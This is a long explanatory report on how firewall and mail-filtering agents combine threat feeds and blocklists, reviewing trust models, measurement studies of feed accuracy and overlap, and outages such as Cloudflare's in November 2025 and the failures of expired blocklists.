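All these figures assume that errors are accidental. Suppose A and B buy some of their data from the same supplier, and an attacker gets 100 harmless addresses into that supplier's data. The agent that requires both listings then makes about 125 wrong blocks instead of 25. The share of its blocks that are correct falls from 98% to 93%, which most administrators would still consider very good.

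The attacker can choose the addresses that matter most, such as the mail servers of the company's bank and largest customers. Counting wrong blocks understates this harm because it treats all addresses as equal, and 100 more wrong blocks add only about 0.1% to the total cost of 84,025. Any particular harmless address has a one in 40,000 chance of ending up in both feeds by accident. The addresses the attacker chose are certain to be in both, yet the agent still calculates that each is 98% likely to be hostile.

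Average-case analysis estimates how often the agent is wrong over ordinary traffic, while worst-case analysis estimates how much damage someone could do by choosing the errors. Independent feeds protect well against accidents, but how well they protect against an attacker depends on how many feeds the attacker can write to and how the agent combines them. Suppose the agent uses two feeds, A and B, and an attacker controls only B. If the agent blocks an address only when both feeds list it, the attacker can unblock any hostile address by deleting it from B, but can't get an address blocked unless A already lists it. If the agent blocks an address when either feed lists it, the attacker can block any address by adding it to B, but can't unblock one that A lists.

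### Biba's low-water-mark rule

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, working on secure military computers at the MITRE Corporation, proposed several rules for keeping unreliable data away from important files. One of them is a pure form of worst-case reasoning. Every program and every file has an integrity level, which for a file reflects the damage that sabotage could do. Whenever a program reads a file, its own level changes:

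new level of program = min(current level of program, level of file)

The program may then write only to files at or below its new level. This is called the low-water-mark rule because the program's level always equals the lowest level it has touched. Biba proved that under this rule data cannot reach a file with a higher level than the one it started from, no matter how many programs and files it passes through. The proof assumes that someone has assigned the levels correctly.

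The rule severely restricts a filtering agent. Suppose the firewall's table of rules has the highest level and a public blocklist has the lowest. An agent that starts at the highest level drops to the lowest when it reads the blocklist, and can then no longer change the firewall. Reading nine excellent feeds as well would not help, because more sources can't raise the minimum. The level never recovers while the program is running, so a single careless read can lock a program out of files it needs until someone restarts it.

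Hardly any agent that reads outside data could work under this rule. Biba also described a looser policy, in which a program may read anything but has to check for itself what it has read. Filtering agents work roughly this way, so they depend entirely on their own checks to protect them from bad data. The strict rule still helps identify who could have changed a decision. For the agent that reads a public blocklist, that includes everyone who can get an entry into the list. The rule doesn't measure how likely any of them is to do so, and a low integrity level is not evidence that the data is wrong.

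### Jøsang's discounting

The best-known alternative weakens a report in proportion to the trust in its source. In the subjective logic that Jøsang sets out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, an opinion about a statement consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). Let (bₛ, dₛ, uₛ) be the agent's opinion of the source, and (bₓ, dₓ, uₓ) the source's opinion on whether an address is hostile. The agent's resulting opinion is:

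- belief = bₛ × bₓ
- disbelief = bₛ × dₓ
- uncertainty = dₛ + uₛ + bₛ × uₓ

In Jøsang's example, a judge hears three witnesses, each with a belief of 0.90 in the same claim. The judge trusts the first witness at 0.90, which yields a belief of 0.81 and an uncertainty of 0.19. The judge distrusts the second, whose testimony yields a belief of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. The judge knows little about the third and trusts them at only 0.10, which yields a belief of 0.09. Jøsang then pools the three opinions with a second formula, the consensus rule, and gets a belief of 0.8135, nearly all of which comes from the trusted witness.

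A judge who distrusts a witness therefore becomes uncertain about the claim, rather than concluding that the opposite is true. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) considers a simpler formula that turns distrust into disbelief, but objects that discounting should generally make an opinion less certain. Jøsang's version is also preferable for security, because if an agent disbelieved whatever was listed in a feed it distrusted, attackers could clear their own addresses by getting them into that feed.

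Jøsang also shows how to derive opinions from experience. After r good and s bad results, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Suppose an agent has checked 100 of feed A's listings and found 45 right and 55 wrong. Its opinion of the feed is then (0.44, 0.54, 0.02). If A lists a new address without reservation, the agent's belief that the address is hostile is 0.44, close to the 45% that Bayes' rule gives.

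With two feeds, the consensus rule no longer matches Bayes' rule. If feed B is equally good and lists the same address, the consensus rule raises the belief to 0.61. Bayes' rule gives 98% if the feeds' errors are independent and 45% if B is a copy. The consensus figure is much too low in the independent case because the formula ignores how rarely either feed lists a harmless address. It is too high if B is a copy, although Jøsang states that the rule is only for independent opinions.

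Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, identify a deeper problem: discounting doesn't correspond to any sensible way of handling evidence. For example, suppose an agent half trusts a supplier, with an opinion of (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the supplier has seen 16 attacks from one address. If the supplier sends one report of 16 sightings, the agent ends up with a belief of 0.44. If it sends two reports of eight sightings each, the agent ends up with 0.57, because the arithmetic treats the same doubt about the supplier as two separate doubts. A supplier can therefore gain influence just by splitting its reports.

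Škorić and colleagues replace Jøsang's rule with one that scales down the evidence according to trust in its source, so the same evidence counts equally whether it arrives in one report or two. But this removes a safeguard in Jøsang's rule, under which the belief from a single report can never exceed the trust in its source. If half trust halves the evidence, a feed that claims 1,000 sightings still produces a belief above 0.99, and someone who has poisoned a feed can claim as many sightings as they like.

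Discounting is still a standard tool. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) includes it, and *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to neural networks. In *PaTAS*, the pooling formula depends on whether the sources are correlated or independent, so the user has to know which they are.

### Can an agent combine weak sources or learn which ones err?

A good agent, however, doesn't have to accept its sources as they are. It can combine many weak ones and learn which of them make mistakes, and both methods can work very well.

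An agent that combines sources can do better than any one of them would allow, because the limit then applies to all of them together. Suppose the agent has ten feeds with independent errors, each as poor as A and so wrong more often than right. If it blocks the addresses that at least three feeds list, it makes about 8,300 right blocks, which is 83% coverage, and only 14 wrong ones.

That result depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which is least plausible for the attacks that matter most. An address that an attacker uses once, against one victim, will appear in none of the ten feeds. Feeds can also share wrong entries when suppliers copy each other or make the same mistake about a shared server. Voting among sources defends against a single poisoned feed, but it fails if three of the feeds take their data from one poisoned supplier.

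An agent can learn how far to trust a source if it can find out afterwards what was true and the source keeps making the same kind of error. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes a system that does this for agents with sensors that report on objects around them. The system keeps a running estimate of how far to trust each agent, based partly on its position and field of view, and gives distrusted agents little influence on the combined picture. Field of view matters because an agent that fails to report an object in plain sight has probably made an error or is lying. Threat feeds can't be tested this way, since an address may be missing only because the supplier never encountered it.

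An agent that reads feeds has to learn from other evidence, mostly complaints, which seldom reveal wrong releases. Its estimates will also be averages over a whole feed, and the attacker's 100 addresses lower feed A's share of correct listings only from 44.7% to 44.2%. If the agent checks a random sample of 100 listings, its margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is far too large to detect that difference.

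An agent gains more from a source that the attacker can't write to. A network under a flood attack can count the incoming packets itself, so the attacker can't hide them by corrupting a threat feed. Mail filters seldom have such direct evidence, because a phishing message from a new address can look like ordinary mail until someone follows the link.

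## How accurate and complete are real threat feeds?

The worked example assumed that feed A lists 40% of hostile addresses and 0.5% of harmless ones. Nobody has such figures for a real feed, because there is no complete list of the internet's hostile addresses to compare it with. Researchers can still measure how much feeds overlap, how late they add entries, and how often they contain entries that are certainly wrong. Their results suggest that feeds miss most of what they are meant to list, but accuracy is harder to measure.

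### Six measures

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) defines six measures for comparing feeds. In the table, n(A) is the number of entries in feed A, and A − B means the entries in A that are not in B.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Volume | n(A) |
| Differential contribution | n(A − B) / n(A) |
| Exclusive contribution | n(A − all other feeds) / n(A) |
| Latency | time from an entry's first appearance in any feed to its appearance in A |
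| Accuracy | correct entries in A / n(A) |
| Coverage | correct entries in A / everything that belongs in A |

The overlap of feed A with feed B is the share of A's entries that also appear in B, or 1 minus the differential contribution, so it changes when A and B are swapped. Dangerrulez Brute, a list of machines that guess passwords, shared 93% of its entries with the much larger Badips SSH, but those entries made up less than 2% of the larger list. Badips SSH listed 88% of the shared entries first. This is consistent with copying, but both lists could have recorded the same attacks independently.

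### A ceiling on accuracy

The first four measures need only the feeds themselves. To calculate accuracy, someone would have to know whether each listed address really sent spam or guessed passwords, and Li and colleagues know of no method that can establish this at scale. They instead collected a set A⁻ of addresses that should never be in a feed, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy:

accuracy of A ≤ n(A − A⁻) / n(A)

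Their set has three parts. The first is unroutable addresses, meaning that no network had announced a route to them in the week before they appeared in the feed. An attacker can forge such an address on a single packet but can't complete a connection from it, so no login attempt can have come from it. The second part is 42,436 addresses that belong to popular websites. The third is the address ranges of five content delivery networks, which serve many sites from shared machines. Criminals use shared machines too, so an entry in this third part may report a real attack, but blocking it would still cut off many legitimate sites.

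Li and colleagues applied this test to 47 feeds of IP addresses, free and paid, that they collected between December 2017 and July 2018. They found unroutable addresses in 33 feeds and addresses of top websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, in 21. Twelve feeds contained reserved addresses, which exist for purposes such as private networks and never appear on the public internet. A basic check by the supplier would have removed the reserved addresses. It is less clear that the unroutable addresses were mistakes. They made up 78.7% of one paid spam feed, whose supplier probably included them on purpose, because some spam lists include address ranges that criminals control but aren't using.

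The ceiling is useful only for identifying bad feeds, because a bad feed can also have a high ceiling. By the study's counts, 43 of the 47 feeds have a ceiling above 97%. The hypothetical feed A, with fewer than half its entries right, could also score above 97% if its wrong entries were ordinary home and office addresses. Even a mostly accurate feed can contain serious mistakes. In a small malware list called Malc0de, at most 19 of the 668 entries added during the study failed the test, but the list contained GitHub's addresses. A firewall that blocked everything on the list would have cut a software company off from its code on GitHub.

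### Coverage and delay

Coverage has a similar ceiling. If A⁺ is a set of addresses that certainly belong in the feed, then:

coverage of A ≤ n(A) / n(A⁺)

Li and colleagues could build such a set for scanning, in which a machine probes many others for weaknesses. They used a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses that the University of California, San Diego monitors. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so the researchers counted a source as a scanner if it contacted 25 of them on the same port within five minutes. In three months they recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The nine scan feeds together listed 425,286 addresses, and 363,799 of these matched recorded scanners, which is a coverage of 1.8%. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day, the feeds covered only around 10%.

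These percentages probably understate how many machines the feeds caught, since one machine can use many addresses in three months. The telescope data is better evidence of accuracy than the ceiling, because the telescope independently recorded 85% of the addresses in the scan feeds. The rate was below 65% for four of the nine feeds and only 8% for one, but a scanner that picks its targets may never reach the telescope.

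Most scan feeds listed a typical address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and the slowest took almost nine days. Feeds also differ in when they drop an entry. One keeps every address for 90 days, while others only publish new addresses and leave customers to decide when to drop them. In three malware feeds, more than 40% of the entries had been there two years earlier, either because the servers were still in use or because nobody had removed the entries.

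### Little overlap, even between expensive feeds

In four of the six threat categories that Li and colleagues studied (botnets, malware, exploits and spam), over 97% of entries appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password guessing and 73% for scanning. Data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

Those measurements are now more than eight years old, but newer comparisons look similar. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) tested three free lists of dangerous domains on a week of real DNS lookups from a research and education network. The lists matched 27, 236 and 2,907 of the 1.79 million different names that users looked up, and none of those names was on all three. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media posts in many languages. Each of the six public feeds it was compared with lacked between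 83.0% and 99.6% of the system's indicators. Of the 1,126 shared indicators, the system had 18.7% first, and the public feeds had the rest at least as early.

Even expensive threat feeds overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors, in a market where such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences normally prevent researchers from seeing this data, but one of the team was an intern at a customer of both vendors. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% for file fingerprints, 2.8% for IP addresses and 4.0% for domains. The vendors' data also had almost no overlap with four large free lists. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average, though this is a rough figure based on only 44 shared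 indicators.

### What low overlap can mean

Low overlap between feeds may mean that suppliers observe different parts of the internet. A company that monitors banks and one that monitors universities will record different attacks, and both can be right. Low overlap can also mean that each feed catches only a small fraction of all threats, or that many entries are errors that no other supplier repeats.

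Capture–recapture, a method for counting wildlife, helps separate these explanations. If vendor 1's indicators were a random sample of everything both vendors are looking for, the share also found in vendor 2's feed would estimate vendor 2's coverage. Bouwman and colleagues compared five months of the two feeds from 2018 and found 13% of vendor 1's indicators in vendor 2's feed and 1.3% of vendor 2's in vendor 1's, which would put vendor 2's coverage at 13% and vendor 1's at 1.3%.

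Both estimates are too low if the vendors watch different victims, and too high if one copies the other. If half of vendor 1's entries were mistakes that vendor 2 didn't share, vendor 2's coverage would be 26% instead of 13%, and it would still miss about three quarters of the threats. Watching different victims could explain much of the gap between feeds that cover different industries, but it is a weaker explanation here because one comparison used subscriptions on the same topics and the other used the same named attackers.

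Suppliers also sometimes disagree about what belongs on a list. Plonka and colleagues mention a frequently visited domain that one curator blocks and another deliberately keeps unblocked. Few lists give reasons for their entries, so a customer can't easily tell whether the first curator has made a mistake or has a broader definition of "threat".

### How buyers judge feeds

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. All 14 valued context that helped them understand an alert. Eleven wanted data clean enough to load straight into their tools. Six mentioned accuracy, by which they mostly meant few false alarms, and only three mentioned price.

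Hardly any of the buyers worried about missing threats. They preferred small, selective feeds because these take less of their analysts' time, although a smaller feed is also likely to miss more. The head of one security operations centre said that a commercial feed even had a "negative value" because most of its alarms were false. This preference makes sense for a team with too many alerts, since each false alarm takes someone an hour while a missing entry produces no alert. It is a poor guide for automatic blocking, where no analyst looks at each false alarm and the customer may hear about a wrong block only if someone complains.

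Few of the buyers measured anything, and one research manager described the evaluation as "just a feeling of the analysts". A team leader at a bank, however, tested four vendors during an attack by an advanced group. The team asked each vendor separately what it knew and compared the answers with its own observations. One vendor had nothing, one was wrong and two were right. The bank repeated the exercise a few times and then chose those two.

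### Richer data has its own problems

Some threat data describes more than addresses. STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression) is a standard format for programs to exchange information about attackers, their methods and the rules for detecting them. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 6 million STIX objects shared by ten public sources between 2014 and 2023. Over 90% were just malware signatures and web addresses. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a detection rule that software could apply directly.

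Web addresses arrived quickly, and 72% were shared on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with dozens of antivirus products. Malware signatures arrived much more slowly. This is a serious weakness because 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours, according to earlier research cited by Jin and colleagues.

About 38% of the objects were duplicates from the same provider, compared with 4% across providers. An agent that counts every report as new evidence will put too much trust in a provider that repeats itself, for the same reason that Jøsang's discounting rule favors a supplier that splits its reports. Jin and colleagues also found incorrect values in 19% of the threat-actor data. They were checking whether producers had used the format as the standard intends, so the figure doesn't show how often reports blamed the wrong group.

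### Correct entries that block innocent people

A correct entry can still lead a filter to block the wrong people, because an IP address often has more than one user. Several households may share an address at the same time, or a provider may reassign a spammer's address to another customer the next day.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) searched 151 public blocklists for addresses that were shared by several users or reassigned from one user to another. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent and checked whether several answered from the same address at once. To find reassigned ones, they used logs from measuring devices in people's homes whose addresses changed daily. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one reassigned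 address. Up to 78 active users shared a single listed address, and some reused addresses stayed listed for all 44 days of the longer observation period.

The 60% includes lists with just one such entry. Of the 2.2 million listed addresses, the researchers identified 29,700 as shared and 22,700 as reassigned, a little over 2% in total. The true number must be higher, because the method for finding shared addresses works only where at least two people use BitTorrent, and the method for finding reassigned ones works only near a measuring device. In a survey of 65 network operators, 59% said they used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about reuse, 76% thought that reassigned addresses made the lists inaccurate.

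Mobile and home internet providers increasingly put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address, a practice called carrier-grade address sharing. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025) examined how Cloudflare's customers treat these addresses. The median share of requests that came from bots was nearly the same for shared addresses (4.8%) and other addresses (4.7%), and the mean was lower for shared addresses (7% against 13.1%). Cloudflare's customers nevertheless limited the number of requests from shared addresses three times as often. A thousand people using the same address can easily exceed a limit that would be generous for one household.

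Giotsas and Fayed find this kind of sharing most common in Africa and parts of Asia, and link it to the small number of addresses available there. That explanation may be too simple. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues including Fayed, examines how traffic is concentrated on addresses in 198 countries and finds no obvious pattern that predicts the concentration.

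Websites share IP addresses even more than users do. Habib and colleagues report that in February 2025 only 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org did not share an address with another domain, while several addresses each served more than 9 million live domains. In 2022, Austrian internet providers blocked a few addresses under a court order against certain websites, and people in the country lost access to thousands of unrelated sites. A filtering agent that blocks a malicious site by its IP address can also block unrelated sites.

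### When platforms disagree

Many organisations check an indicator on several platforms and combine the answers. Ali, Hwang and Lin (2025) automated this in *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence*. In February 2025 they checked 600 indicators on VirusTotal, AlienVault and MetaDefender, and merged the answers for each indicator into one verdict, giving more weight to answers backed by more sources. The combined verdict matched VirusTotal's for 79.4% of the indicators, AlienVault's for 87.4% and MetaDefender's for 39.6%.

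These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. The combined verdict is built from the platforms' own answers, so AlienVault's high score shows that the verdict usually matched its answers, and all three platforms could be wrong together. Most of the indicators were presumably malicious, since the method takes them from published threat reports, so the test is of little use for estimating wrong blocks.

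AlienVault differed from the combined verdict on 12.6% of the indicators and MetaDefender on 60.4%, so the two differed from each other on at least 47.8%. In each of those cases, at least one of them was wrong or had no answer. At least one platform therefore failed on 23.9% or more of the indicators (half of 47.8%), but these figures don't show which.

### A 2026 test that includes quiet cases

In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) used a study design from epidemiology. They collected 54 confirmed attacks on services such as power grids and hospitals, and 12 comparison cases of disclosed weaknesses with no publicly reported attack within 180 days. They then checked which public sources had published something about each case. The table shows five of the ten source types in their results.

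| Source | Attacks covered (of 54) | Quiet cases covered (of 12) | Share of covered cases that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by leading security vendors | 42 | 4 | 91.3% |
| US government attack alerts | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities | 9 | 4 | 69.2% |
| National Vulnerability Database | 11 | 11 | 50.0% |
| US advisories on industrial control systems | 4 | 8 | 33.3% |

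The last two sources score badly because they are meant to list weaknesses whether or not anyone attacks them. Emeksiz and colleagues rightly treat this as a difference in purpose. A hospital should use the vulnerability database to decide what to repair, but should not treat each new entry as a sign of an attack.

The percentages in the last column depend on the mix of 54 attacks and 12 quiet cases, as the researchers acknowledge. With 100 quiet cases for every attack, the figure for vendor research would fall from 91.3% to about 2%. The government alerts' perfect score is also uncertain, because a source that covered none of 12 quiet cases could still cover up to 22% of such cases in the long run.

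Two types of source together covered 92.6% of the attacks, which seems to contradict the tiny coverage in other studies. The main reason for the difference is that Emeksiz and colleagues measured coverage by attack rather than by address. A source that published one of a hundred addresses used in an attack counts as covering that attack, even though it listed only 1% of the addresses. They also included an attack only if some public source had published a related signal by the day it happened, so attacks without any warning are missing from the count. Finally, they counted signals that appeared after the attack, although the top source still ranked first without them.

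### What blocking needs and what an investigation needs

A feed that lists only one of a hundred malicious addresses may be enough for an investigator, who can start from that address and may find the other 99 in the organisation's own logs. An agent that blocks only listed addresses would let those 99 through.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend different feeds for analysts and firewalls. An analyst can use a feed with high coverage and poor accuracy because they can discard the wrong entries. For a firewall, accuracy and speed should usually matter more than coverage, assuming that wrong blocks do more harm than missed attacks. Li and colleagues also recommend putting accuracy ahead of coverage when using a feed to label training data for a machine-learning filter.

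How accurate blocking must be depends on the relative harm of a wrong block and a missed attack. Under the rule from earlier, the agent needs to be right only 9% of the time if a missed attack is ten times worse than a wrong block, but 91% of the time if the reverse is true. Those percentages apply to the connections the agent blocks, whereas a feed's accuracy is the share of its entries that are correct. A wrong entry for an address that nobody contacts does no harm, while a single wrong entry for GitHub could affect every programmer in a company.

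An organisation can better estimate how well a feed would work for it by testing the feed on its own network. Li and colleagues suggest recording all traffic in and out, identifying the real incidents, and checking which of them the feed would have caught and what else it would have blocked. This takes a lot of work and misses any incident the organisation failed to notice, but it measures wrong blocks on the network where the feed would be used.

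The right response to a doubtful entry also depends on the attack. During a flooding attack, Ramanathan and colleagues would block every listed address, even those shared by innocent people, because the network may otherwise go down for everyone. For spam, they suggest greylisting the shared addresses, so that the mail server rejects a message at first and accepts it if the sender's server tries again.

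## What happens when a source is wrong by accident?

Even a good feed contains a few wrong entries. Occasionally a whole source breaks because of a programming mistake, a lapsed registration or one careless report, and every agent that relies on it can go wrong at once. If an agent detects the fault, it can fail open, letting all traffic through, or fail closed, stopping all of it. If it doesn't detect the fault, it keeps filtering with bad data, a silent error that can cause wrong blocks, wrong releases or both.

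### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's software gives web requests a bot score, which customers use to decide which visitors to keep out of their sites. The score comes from a machine-learning model, and the model reads a "feature file", a list of the traits it should consider. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends each version to every machine in its network so that the model keeps up with new bots. On 18 November 2025, a bad version of the file caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. It happened in four steps:

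1. At 11:05 (all times are UTC), engineers began changing permissions on the database cluster. Users had been querying its tables through a database called "default", while the data itself was in another database, "r0". The change made the r0 tables visible too, so that limits and access rights could apply to each user separately.
2. The query that builds the feature file asked for a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. On the updated parts of the cluster it now returned columns from both databases, so the file contained duplicate features.
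3. The longer file exceeded a limit of 200 features. Cloudflare's software reserves memory for features in advance, and the limit left plenty of room because the model used only about 60.
4. Every machine received the file, and the module that calculates bot scores failed when it tried to load it.

Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling the 60 features in use would give only 120. To pass 200, the query must have returned more than three rows per feature in use, perhaps because the table also had columns for features the model didn't use.

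The permission change was sound in itself. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) argues that neither team could reasonably have caught the problem in review, because the database team didn't own the query and the bot team didn't own the permissions. That's fair about review, but a program could have counted the rows in the finished file before sending it out. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks data from users.

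### One bad file, several kinds of failure

At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles web traffic, to a new one. The new proxy crashed when it loaded the file, and visitors to many websites got an error page. ThousandEyes (2025), an outside monitoring service, recorded server errors from about 11:30 and found no problem with the network connections.

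The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of 0. According to Cloudflare's documentation, 1 means automated, 2 to 29 likely automated and 30 to 99 likely human, while 0 means that the system has not computed a score. A rule that blocked every score below 30 would therefore have blocked everyone, while one that blocked only a score of 1 would have let in every bot. Cloudflare reports that customers with rules against bots saw many wrong blocks, and that customers of the old proxy whose rules didn't use the score were unaffected. *Cloudflare's Nov 18 Outage, Translated and Dissected* (Feng, 2025) summarises the whole outage as a system that misclassified traffic as bots and blocked it, but this describes only the old proxy.

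When Cloudflare's mail filter lost access to a source of sender reputations, it in effect failed open for that source and kept using the others. It still delivered mail but caught less spam, and some checks for newly registered domains didn't work. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.

The company's login service, which controls access to its customers' internal applications, failed closed. People who tried to log in got an error page, though those already logged in could keep working. This is the safer way for a login service to fail, because letting strangers into a company's systems would usually do more harm than keeping staff out for an hour and a half.

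Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel either, because its login page uses a bot test that had stopped loading. A customer whose rule was blocking every visitor might not have been able to reach the setting to turn it off.

### Why it looked like an attack

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customers' traffic. The team didn't trace it to the feature file until 13:37, partly because they suspected a flood attack.

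One reason was that the errors came and went. A faulty program usually stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas an attacker can stop and start at will. The errors were intermittent because the permission change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so each run of the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the cluster it ran on. If a share p of the cluster had the new permissions and each run landed on a random part, each file was bad with probability p. The chance that the network switched between working and failing from one file to the next was then 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when the change is half finished. Once the whole cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

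Given what they knew, Cloudflare's team reasonably suspected an attack. The company's status page had also gone down, even though it runs on separate infrastructure, and a botnet called Aisuru had recently launched a series of large traffic floods. An attack would have explained both failures, which in fact coincided by chance.

Fixing the problem took less time than diagnosing it. The team stopped the creation of new files at 14:24 and had a good file in place by 14:30, which restored most traffic. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06.

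The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 had a similar cause. The company sent its security software a data file that called for 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. The program read past the end of its data and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed on every restart, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to repair these by hand, which took days in some organisations, whereas Cloudflare could replace its file centrally.

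### Blocklists that listed everyone

A DNS blocklist can fail by returning "listed" for every address on the internet. A mail server that refuses mail on any match will then refuse all mail.

Some operators deliberately make a list match every address after closing it, because neglected mail servers go on querying it. The Abusive Host Blocking List (AHBL) had run since 2003 and closed in 2014. *Reminder* (2014) quotes a last warning that AHBL's operator, Brielle Bruns, posted on 26 December, and the list began to match every address on 1 January 2015. According to a notice from AHBL's website, which Dennis copied in *Must remove dnsbl.ahbl.org from external spamlist*, there were still too many queries to justify the expense of serving people who "refuse to properly maintain their mail servers". For the users of those servers, the effect was accidental, because it came from a configuration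 that nobody had updated.

Osirusoft did the same before AHBL. After an attack overwhelmed its servers in August 2003, it had no valid data and listed everything. A copy of its website from May 2008 still contains a request for people to get their internet providers to stop using Osirusoft.

After the Open Relay Database (ORDB), another blocklist, closed on 18 December 2006, queries to it timed out for 15 months. A mail server that gets no reply normally accepts the message, so servers that still used ORDB let mail through without this check, and many administrators evidently never noticed. On 25 March 2008 the list began to match every address. Siles (2008) writes in *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* that servers using it immediately blocked all incoming mail, and that his own provider had fixed the problem by the next day.

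Lewis and Sergeant advise operators not to close a list this way because of the disruption it causes. Levine used to agree, but in *When DNSBLs go bad* (2015) he writes that it takes some pressure to get neglected mail servers to stop using dead lists.

The pressure often has no effect. Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) points out that many servers use a blocklist only as part of a score, so a listing doesn't block anything by itself. Word to the Wise's *List the world!* (2018) adds that a badly run list probably already had a very small weight, so nobody notices when it starts to match everyone. Levine's experience is consistent with this. He runs a small list, and some administrators query misspelled versions of its name. For years he has answered all these queries with "listed" and deliberately insulting messages. The queries keep coming, even though a server that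 refused mail on that basis would receive none.

A small weight limits the damage but also makes it harder to notice. If a list with weight w matches everyone, every score rises by w, which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by w. With a weight of 0.2 and a threshold of 5, the filter wrongly refuses only harmless messages that would otherwise have scored between 4.8 and 5. This may continue for years because there is no sudden loss of mail to investigate. The points from several dead lists can also add up. If a filter quarantines mail at 3 points, six dead lists at half a point each would make it quarantine every message unless an allowlist entry prevented it.

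### Expired domains and the SpamCop case

More often, a blocklist starts to match everyone because its domain has expired. The registrar, or a speculator who buys the domain, usually points every name under it to a server that hosts a page of advertisements. Every blocklist lookup then returns that server's address, which most mail servers treat as a listing. Spam Resource's *Dead DNSBLs* (2020) reports that this happened to a list run by Webiron, and warns that affected filters would block all incoming mail.

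The argument about small weights doesn't hold for a well-known list. SpamCop, a blocklist owned by the network company Cisco, let its domain expire at the end of January 2021. Some products from the security company Sophos included SpamCop in a default group of blocklists, so it could block mail for customers who had never chosen it. Sophos' *Advisory* (2021) notes that the logged reason was "Sender IP address is blacklisted". An administrator who read this would probably have suspected the sender rather than the list.

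HetrixTools, a service that checks blocklists for its customers, noticed an unusual rise in listings on 31 January and switched SpamCop off (HetrixTools, 2021). The domain's public record, posted in the forum thread *Domain spamcop.net expired* (linuxpl, 2021), shows a change at 16:04 UTC that day, presumably the renewal. Some mail servers kept blocking mail after that because the correction had not yet reached every DNS server. HetrixTools re-enabled the list the next day. Cisco had renewed the domain for only one year, according to TechRadar's *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain registration blunder*.

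### One refusal, opposite results

A list can also be working normally while its operator refuses to serve a particular user. Spamhaus used to answer such users' queries as if every address were unlisted, and many didn't know that their mail was unprotected. In 2021 it introduced error codes to make the problem visible.

Two administrators whose servers used the hosting company Hetzner reported very different results. *spamhaus public resolver problem (again?)* (brt, 2025) describes mail servers rejecting messages in May 2025 with the note "Error: open resolver". Delivery resumed once brt removed the Spamhaus list from the configuration. *Rspamd DBL checks disabled because of the use of an open DNS?* describes more phishing getting through in December 2025. The filter had recognised the error code and correctly scored it 0.00, so it treated links to malicious sites as if it had no information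 about them. The administrator found the cause only by reading message headers.

The same refusal made one filter fail closed and the other fail open. More users may have this problem, because Spamhaus (2026) also announced error codes for queries from Oracle's network. It advised customers there to switch to a different free service by 15 April.

### The blocking of Google Drive in Italy

Piracy Shield is an Italian system for blocking illegal streams of football matches. It works like a blocklist with legal force, although it is not a security product. Rights holders enter domains and IP addresses, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. On 19 October 2024, the platform received a report naming a Google Drive domain and one of Google's IP addresses. Providers blocked both, and people across Italy lost access to their files. The Italian news agency ANSA's *Anti-piracy shield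 halts Google Drive* (2024) describes the block as a mistake. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll* attributes it to the sports streaming company DAZN.

The domain name contained both "google" and "drive", so almost anyone who looked at it would have seen the problem. But the 30-minute deadline leaves little time for a person to look. Piracy Shield also has an allowlist, but this domain evidently wasn't on it. An allowlist protects only the domains somebody has thought to add, and a large company can have thousands.

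TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder* reports that the first failures appeared shortly after 6 p.m. and that access was almost completely gone by about 9 p.m. Twelve hours after the block began, around 20% of the population still couldn't reach Google Drive because the IP address was still blocked. TorrentFreak is strongly critical of Piracy Shield and doesn't explain how it arrived at the 20%, so that figure is best treated as a rough estimate. The slow recovery is better supported because it was visible in outage graphs. Each provider had to remove two blocks, and the 30-minute deadline applied only to adding them.

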